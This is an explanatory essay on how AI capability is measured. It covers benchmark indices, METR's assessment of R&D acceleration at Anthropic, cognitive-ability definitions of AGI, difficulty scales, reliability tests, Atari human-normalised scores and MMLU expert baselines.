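A real fit uses many models and benchmarks, so a single unlucky score matters much less. But a mistake that affects all the high scores on a test does not average out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks at four measures of progress and finds a clear acceleration in several of them in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

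Lewis offers another explanation. New benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also multiplied in 2024, and reasoning models are strongest in these subjects. As a general index adds more reasoning tests, it will show reasoning models pulling ahead. He found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values. WeirdML, the only one of the four measures that showed no acceleration, is a single, unchanging benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.

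He calls this evidence far from conclusive, which seems right. The new benchmarks may simply be steeper, in which case the method already accounts for this. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models tested on them were recent and scored near the maximum. And a single benchmark may have missed an acceleration elsewhere. There may well have been a real acceleration in 2024, but agreement between several measures is weaker evidence for it if their questions all changed at the same time.

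### Faulty questions

Some questions have wrong stored answers, so a model loses marks for being right. These errors matter most for scores near the maximum. If 4% of the stored answers on the easy test in the example are wrong, the highest possible score is 96%. C's 95% is then almost perfect, and its lead over B grows from about 1 unit to more than 2. The second year's progress becomes almost 1.9 times the first year's, although no model's score has changed. Epoch can adjust its curves for guessing and for a maximum below 100%, but this only helps if it has a good estimate of the maximum.

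Researchers can look for faulty questions without reading all of them. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to six models 20 times each and ranked the models by their overall results. Stronger models should get each question right more often than weaker ones, so Hu and colleagues flagged a question for review if weaker models clearly did better on it. They repeated this with three different groups of models.

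On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged 48 to 58% of the questions, depending on the group. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged 4 to 8%. The method can flag up to 5% of sound questions by chance, so the MATH figures are not much of a concern, but the GPQA figures need an explanation.

The result shows that many GPQA questions fail to rank these models in the expected order, and the index assumes that order. It does not show that half of the questions are faulty. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged questions and found real faults in the content or scoring of some, but a weak model may also happen to know a fact that a stronger one doesn't. Two of the three groups contained only models from one family with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current models.

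A model can also have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. This problem is known as contamination. If it affects one benchmark, the model scores higher there than the formula predicts, but the same happens when a developer has made the model good at that kind of work, and the fit provides no way to distinguish the two cases. If recent models have seen the questions from many of the benchmarks, their scores rise together, and the formula overestimates their capability.

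### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

In November 2026, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. One of the main sources for this finding is a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic calculates itself. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models.

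METR's overall judgement compares the pace of improvement in models' capabilities on well-specified tasks in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. According to quotations in the newsletter thezvi, METR considers the estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

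Saying that one rate is 1.9 times another requires an interval scale. The ratio does not depend on the choice of anchors, but it does depend on the choice of curve, the slopes of the newest benchmarks and the errors near the top of the older ones. The confidence interval does not account for all of these. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses that METR tried, so at the low end there is hardly any acceleration.

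The figure also depends on which models METR included. With models from all developers, it was 1.4. METR said the difference may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

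METR had other evidence, but little of it measures the speed of progress directly. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't make the size of the acceleration any less uncertain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly helps them with their work and seldom contributes entirely on its own.

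In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. Still, the 12-fold figure is compatible with work as a whole going about twice as fast, which would happen if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest.

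METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to keep confidential information from being made public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

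Readers outside the company therefore have good reason to believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, since nearly all the published estimates and what employees told METR support this. They have much less reason to believe that the pace has doubled, because the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

A limit on the rate of progress is hard to enforce unless the company decides in advance which benchmarks, curve and starting period it will use, because the same models could otherwise fall on either side of the limit. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatic acceleration" of its research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed Anthropic's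 early warning threshold, while accepting that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

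## Scoring AI on ten human mental abilities

Epoch's index depends on which benchmarks people happen to have built. Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test AI systems on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and it scores systems from 0 to 100%, with 100% counting as AGI.

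### Where the list comes from

The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating digits are also good at repeating words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom.

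One version, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and made ten categories from the rest. They kept vision and hearing, and split long-term memory into storing new memories and retrieving old ones.

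Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. Reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for inferring rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and they let people test a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

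### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
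| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but 12 of those points came from handling images and sound: 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and 2 for the parts of working memory that involve pictures. GPT-4 scored zero on all of these because the tested version couldn't take in images or sound. The other 18 points came from reasoning, maths, reading and writing, and general knowledge. Those 18 points are probably a better measure than the full 30 of how much AI has improved at thinking.

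Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a university degree requires. A typical graduate might well score below 100%, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it is 57% as intelligent as an educated adult.

The total also depends on how the list divides the mind into abilities. If long-term memory counted as one ability, as it does in McGrew's version, and the resulting nine abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%. Both models are old now, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed totals only for these two.

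### What a total can hide

A system that scored 9 out of 10 on every ability would have the same 90% total as one that scored 10 on nine abilities and 0 on storing new memories, but the second system would forget each conversation as soon as it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

We could also combine the scores by taking only the lowest one, or by using the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root.

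| System | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (9 on everything) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Forgetful (10 on nine, 0 on one) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

The minimum and the geometric mean both give the forgetful system a zero, which reflects its inability to store memories. But they give GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero too, so they don't distinguish between those models. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If a lenient grader gave the forgetful system one point for memory storage, its sum would rise from 90 to 91%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 79%.

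The best way to combine the scores depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Someone who wants a document translated may not care whether the system will remember it tomorrow, but a personal assistant with no memory is a poor one, however good it is at maths. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores together, but they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which is a better argument for using the lowest score.

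*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averaging the results of a range of rules for combining the ten scores, from strict to lenient, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. A milder change is to average the square roots of the ten scores and square the result, which gives low scores slightly more weight than a sum does. GPT-4 then gets 15% and GPT-5 gets 49%, so GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's instead of about twice.

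### Do the abilities that separate people also separate machines?

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in people's test scores, so an ability that all adults have to much the same degree hardly shows up. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note that hiring works similarly. Employers look for the skills that distinguish candidates and take for granted basics such as an accountant's ability to remember her colleagues' names from one week to the next.

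Machines don't share those basics. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks for maths and none for storing memories. Prunty and colleagues add that human tests are usually short and prone to contamination, so a model can pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs and still fail in a new situation.

Some of the ten abilities may also not mean much for a machine. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems. These two make up a fifth of the AGI score, and without them GPT-5 would get 62.5%. Deriving a list from the machines' own results instead is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues point to two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart, that found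 different factors because the models had changed.

Hendrycks and colleagues have reasonable grounds for using the human list anyway. People are the only example of general intelligence we have, and the researchers consider the theory behind the list the best-supported account of how human abilities fit together. Testing abilities separately also shows when a system uses a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of past work each time, but this takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on jobs that build up weeks of material. A search tool can also hide a model's unreliable recall of facts.

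But someone still has to decide what counts as covering up a weakness. An assistant that looks up its notes from yesterday can answer questions about yesterday, and a grader could reasonably give it points for memory or refuse them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the established theory makes the definition harder to change at will, though people still have to choose how to treat memory, weight the abilities and adapt the human tests.

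Some people conclude that humans and AI don't belong on one scale. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words. The model could write code and speak dozens of languages, but it produced 401. One reader replied that a newer model managed the task. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the long-term trend well enough. That may be true, but a single line doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give a system today.

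### Comparing a system with a range of people

Google DeepMind's alternative gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Shane Legg, who earlier defined universal intelligence with Hutter, is a co-author.

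Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of these people the system beats. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They would also test the whole system with its built-in tools, including any memory tool that comes with the product.

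This gives "human level" a definite but demanding meaning. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample, but few people score above the median on everything. If scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would. Such a system would therefore be more consistently good than most of the people it was compared with.

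Percentiles have the same limits as other rankings. Near the middle, where many people have similar scores, a small improvement can move a system past many of them. Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that all score above the best person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have faculties that people lack.

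The profiles in their paper are hypothetical because many of the tests don't exist yet. They found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When Google published the framework in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to build the missing tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### Rating the tasks instead

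Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they need no more mathematical skill. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

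The researchers had GPT-4o rate how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands of each ability. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's level on one ability, they took the questions that demanded no other ability more and found the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, that level was 4.3 for natural science. The model answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If each of the hardest questions had appeared 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore the 4.3, would have stayed the same. Unlike a score in Epoch's index, the result also doesn't depend on which other models took the tests.

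Prunty and colleagues, who use the same method, compare it to the high jump. We can predict an athlete's next jump better if we know that she can clear two metres than if we know that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage leaves out how high the bar was. The method scores a model on several abilities separately. A model at level 2 in logic will probably fail a task that requires level 4 in logic, however much it knows about chemistry.

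To test this, Zhou and colleagues built one predictor per model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's demand levels. On questions like those used to train it, the predictor separated successes from failures about as well as the best methods based on the wording of the questions, and its probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks it had not seen, it did substantially better than those methods. They attribute this to wording-based methods learning clues that stop working when the type of task changes.

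This is good evidence that the scales capture some of what makes questions hard for AI. It is weaker evidence about how AI would handle new tasks in an office, because the study covered 15 language models and text-only questions, and even the unseen tasks came from benchmarks. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which abilities their work needs, and combined the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. They recommend using the results only to choose which tasks to try out with AI, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not what level of it their work needed.

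The levels aren't obviously equal steps, since Prunty and colleagues set them partly by intuition about how many people could meet each demand. The scales are therefore better for matching systems to tasks than for measuring how much a system has improved.

### Getting easy questions right every time

We can't count on an AI system that solves hard problems to solve easier ones of the same kind. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark to measure how reliably models answer easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which are grouped into 136 families, each with one prompt and three close variations on it. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

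Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On single attempts, the top five answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly, and all five could solve every family of four prompts if given four attempts. Under a stricter rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% under that rule.

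If a model got 97% of answers right and its errors were independent, it would complete only 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher because errors cluster: some prompts cause repeated errors and others cause none. Clustered errors are better for users than random ones. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures.

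The stricter rule also widens the gaps between the best models. Their single-attempt scores are within about 2 percentage points of one another, but their family scores range from 80.5 to 92.4%. Part of that spread comes from the rule itself, because requiring 16 correct answers magnifies small differences. The margin of error is also large, at roughly 6 points either way for a score of about 86%, because there are only 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks first, is probably better than the fifth model, but its lead over the second could be due to chance.

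Most of the remaining errors involve vision. Images appear in 316 of the prompts (58%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), but mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual mistakes than with text. That fits GPT-5's low marks for vision on the AGI score, although the exam uses different tests and newer models.

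The exam isn't a fair sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started a family with a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to people. Models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than on these.

People also make mistakes on these first questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters had to get each one right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' average on the whole exam. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure should be higher, but we can't tell from a single-attempt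 average whether people would beat 85.8%.

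## Atari games: scores in units of one human player

Video games compute scores automatically, so nobody has to grade an AI system's play. Researchers have tested AI systems for years on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. But the games use different point scales. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect Chopper Command.

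*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software most of these researchers use, describes an early attempt to put the games on one scale by dividing each score by the score from random play. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so programs that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program got a normalised score above 1. The paper also considers using human players as a reference, but cautions that people often don't play for points and that they have knowledge of the world that a general-purpose program lacks.

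Google DeepMind used a human reference anyway. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games by trial and error, with only the pixels on the screen and the score to go on. For each game, Mnih and colleagues set 0% at the score of random play and 100% at the score of a professional games tester:

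human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

The tester played "under controlled conditions" and, like DQN, without sound. Mnih and colleagues counted a score of 75% or more as human level, which DQN reached on 29 of the 49 games.

Subtracting the random score matters because random play can earn many points in some games. In Crazy Climber, it earns about 10,800 points and the human reference score is about 35,800, so without the subtraction, random play would count as 30% of human performance.

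Within one game, the formula works well because equal differences in percentages are equal differences in points. But the unit is the human tester's lead over random play, which represents a different level of achievement in each game.

### One very good game

In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the commonly used reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they are 68.4 and 42,054.7. Suppose one agent is excellent at Breakout and poor at Seaquest, while another plays both about as well as the human reference.

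| Agent | Breakout points | Seaquest points | Breakout, normalised | Seaquest, normalised | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 400 | 4,000 | 1,383% | 9% | 696% |
| All-rounder | 31 | 42,000 | 102% | 100% | 101% |

The specialist's Breakout result is (400 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7) = 13.83, or 1,383%. Judged by its mean over the two games, the specialist is about seven times as good as a human, although it gets less than a tenth of the human result in one of them.

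The human player's scores determine how much a point in each game adds to an agent's mean. One extra point in Breakout raises the mean as much as 1,458 extra points in Seaquest. If the human player had finished twice as far above random play in Breakout, the specialist's mean would have been 350%, even with the same play from the specialist. A poor human performance in one game gives that game a large weight in every agent's average. Nobody chose that weight, whereas some composite indices use weights that people chose.

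Games also differ in how far above the human score an agent can get. An agent that wins every point in Pong gets only 118%, because the human reference player usually wins comfortably. In Breakout, an agent that equals the human world record of 864 gets 2,994%.

Real agents' average scores have the same problem. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, reported a mean human-normalised score of 9,620% over 57 games for their agent, GDI-H³. The median, which is the score on the middle game when all 57 are ranked by score, was 1,146%. The agent scored 226,717% on James Bond, which accounts for about 41% of the mean.

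### How good was the human player?

A score above 100% shows that an agent beat the reference player, but human world records are far higher than that player's scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) converted those records to the usual human-normalised scale and reported a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, one of the best agents at the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

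The median is the more trustworthy of the two record figures, because about 85% of the mean comes from Video Pinball, by the scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list. The record in that game is 89 million points, but the human reference score of 17,668 is only 1,947 points above their random player's score. Dividing by such a small gap gives the record holder about 4.6 million percent. Other researchers use a random score of 0 for Video Pinball, which would cut that figure to about 505,000% and the mean over all games to about 23,800%, but leave the median at 4,400%.

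Researchers don't agree on what to call the reference player either. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the baseline as a beginner's. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calls it the human average, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls it expert, although both took the scores from the same earlier paper. DeepMind's announcement of DQN, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), compares the program with "a professional human player", which suggests a stronger player than a games tester.

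### Points, time and skill

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed setting 100% at the human world record instead. On that scale, Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow, had a median score of 3.1%, so in half of the games it covered no more than about 3% of the distance between random play and the record.

That is true of points, but not necessarily of skill. Suppose points come in at a steady rate and a record holder lasts five hours. An agent that plays exactly the same way but loses its last life after ten minutes scores about 3% of the record. It lacks the record holder's consistency, but perhaps little else. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the agent, because a world record is the best game anyone has registered, while the agent's score is an average over 100 consecutive games.

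Time limits also have a large effect on scores. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, good agents never die, so their scores depend almost entirely on how long they are allowed to play. They score six times as much in 30 minutes as in five, and researchers had used both limits. When several agents survive until the limit, small differences between their scores are weak evidence of which one plays better.

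Human record holders had played for several hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit for agents, apart from a practical maximum of 100 hours.

| Time allowed | Median for Rainbow-IQN (world record = 100%) | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 1 |
| No limit | 3.13% | 4 |

In three games, Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours. It clearly beats people at these games, but part of its advantage is that it doesn't get tired.

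Other test conditions affect scores about as much as several years of research. Atari games on the standard software are fully predictable, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues followed an earlier recommendation to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. They also gave the agent all 18 actions instead of only the useful ones, and stopped telling it during training when it had lost a life. Under these rules, Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. This 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same rules.

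A low score can also come from the way an agent learns. Many Atari agents, including Rainbow, count every reward as at most one point during training, which makes learning more stable across games with very different scoring. In Bowling, this teaches the agent to avoid strikes and knock down a few pins at a time, because many small rewards then count for more than one big one. Rainbow learned to collect these capped rewards well, but its human-normalised score in Bowling, which is based on the game's own points, was 5%.

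### How the reference can pick the winner

Changing the reference player can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose agent X scores 20 and 10 on two games, and agent Y scores 10 and 20. Suppose also that random play scores zero in both, so normalising means dividing by the reference player's score.

| Agent | Raw scores | Divided by (20, 10) | Mean | Divided by (10, 20) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
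| X | 20, 10 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Y | 10, 20 | 0.5, 2 | 1.25 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Y wins if the reference player scores 20 and 10, and X wins if the reference player scores 10 and 20. In both cases, the winner is the agent less like the reference player. An agent gains 100 percentage points by scoring double the reference in one game but loses only 50 by scoring half the reference in the other, so an uneven agent scores higher overall.

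The geometric mean removes this advantage. X and Y both score 1 with either reference player, since 2 × 0.5 = 1 × 1. Changing the reference player multiplies every agent's geometric mean by the same factor, so the agents' ranking stays the same. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean in 1986 for averaging normalised benchmark results.

The geometric mean doesn't work well for Atari games because normalised scores can be zero or negative. In Fan's tables, an agent called IMPALA has 0% on Freeway and Venture, so its geometric mean would be zero. Another agent, LASER, has −101% on Skiing, which is worse than random play, and a geometric mean makes no sense with negative scores. The random score also affects comparisons between agents, because the formula subtracts it from each agent's result before dividing, whereas the human score cancels out.

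The choice of reference can change which agent ranks higher, even with the median instead of the mean. Fan reports that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead with a model of the game it has learned, has a much higher median than GDI-H³ on the usual human scale. When the same play is scored against world records, GDI-H³ has the higher median.

The agent with more points in a game always has the higher normalised score, whoever the reference player is, as long as that player beats random play. DeepMind's claim that DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of 49 games would therefore hold with a better or worse player, but its claim that DQN reached human level on 29 games depends on how good the player was. Counting wins ignores their size, however, so a one-point lead in Pong counts as much as a huge lead in Seaquest.

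### What medians and caps leave out

Researchers have mostly dealt with extreme scores by changing how they summarise scores across games. Suppose two agents, one uneven and one steady, play eight games. The uneven agent's normalised scores are 0, 0, 50, 80, 120, 150, 600 and 7,000%. The steady agent scores 90% on four games and 110% on the other four.

| Summary | Uneven agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
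| Mean | 1,000% | 100% |
| Median | 100% | 100% |
| Interquartile mean | 100% | 100% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 66% | 95% |

The median stops one enormous score from dominating, but it mostly ignores how high or low the other scores are. The uneven agent's median would be the same if it scored 70 million percent on its best game, or if it improved from 0 to 70% on its worst two. Rainbow's median of 231% in Fan's tables is its score on Kung-Fu Master, the middle game when its scores are ranked. Fan objects that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the few games near the middle, and recommends reporting the mean as well.

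The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to a change in one game. But it still doesn't show the uneven agent's complete failure on two games, which could matter a lot to someone who wants an agent that can learn anything.

Capping scores limits how much any one game can contribute to an agent's average. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, was the first to beat the human reference score on all 57 standard games, and its developers used scores capped at 100%. It ranks above MuZero on capped scores, but MuZero has the higher mean and median without the cap. Agent57 is better evidence that one program can match a games tester on every game. The capped score makes this clear because it ignores how far an agent exceeds the tester. For the same reason, an agent that has reached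 100% on every game can't raise its score by improving further.

Scaling scores to world records leaves more room for improvement, but the mean can still be misleading. GDI-H³ has a mean of 154% on the record scale, though it beat the record in only 22 of 57 games. In James Bond, it scored 620,780 points against a record of 45,550. That game alone adds about 24 percentage points to the mean. Fan also reports a version that caps every game at 200% of the record, which reduces that contribution to less than 4 points.

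The human records are probably not equally strong. Rainbow's reported score on Up 'n Down was 125,755 points, well above the human record of 82,840 that Toromanoff and colleagues found, while most of its scores on other games were a small fraction of the record. Fewer people may have competed seriously at Up 'n Down, in which case beating its record is less of an achievement.

### Old agents and an old yardstick

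GDI-H³ broke 22 records, leaving 35 standing in 2022, though later agents may have broken some of those. Fan and Xiao concluded that truly superhuman Atari agents were still a long way off. Their results support this if "superhuman" means better than the best people at every game, but Agent57 had already outscored the reference player on every game two years earlier.

None of these scores account for how much an agent practised. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts into 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than Atari's games had existed. GDI-H³ used 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Fan suggests dividing the normalised score by the number of training frames, which is a crude version of Chollet's idea of measuring skill per unit of experience. This ratio has every problem of the normalised score, and it can also be very high for an agent that learns very little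 from almost no practice.

Researchers still use the old human scores, although they have become more careful about averaging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) both report the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) uses the human scale but also explains how to replace the human baseline with an older agent, Double DQN. This makes sense for testing whether a new method improves on an old one, because anyone can rerun the older agent under the same conditions.

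*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) still used 1.7 and 30.5 for Breakout. Lu and colleagues studied agents that learn an internal simulation of a game, and trained new players entirely inside those simulations. In the real games, the new players did worse than the original agents in 22 to 26 of the 26, depending on the type of agent. This finding doesn't depend on the human scores, which the paper used only to compare the size of the drops in performance across games.

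*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests agents on altered versions of Atari games but uses human scores from the original games, assuming that the changes would hardly affect people. The paper acknowledges that testing people on the altered games would be the correct method. If the changes also make a game harder for people, the original human score is too high a baseline, and the agents look worse relative to people than they are.

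## Exams and question sets: where expert-level figures come from

The Atari baseline came from a person who played the games. Developers often compare language models with "human experts" on an exam or question set, but in some cases no expert took the test.

### MMLU: an estimate that became a rival

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, and leading models now score above 90% on it. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, scored 34.5%.

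Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert figure differently, using people's scores on the real exams behind the questions. A test-taker at the 95th percentile of the medical licensing exam gets about 87% right, so they used that figure for professional medicine. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess". Their combined estimate was about 89.8%.

That was a sensible rough target in 2020, when the best model tested scored 48.9%. But to meet it, a person would have to be near the top in law, medicine, physics and 54 other subjects at once. The estimate is also imprecise. If the figures for half the subjects were two points too high, it would be about one point too high.

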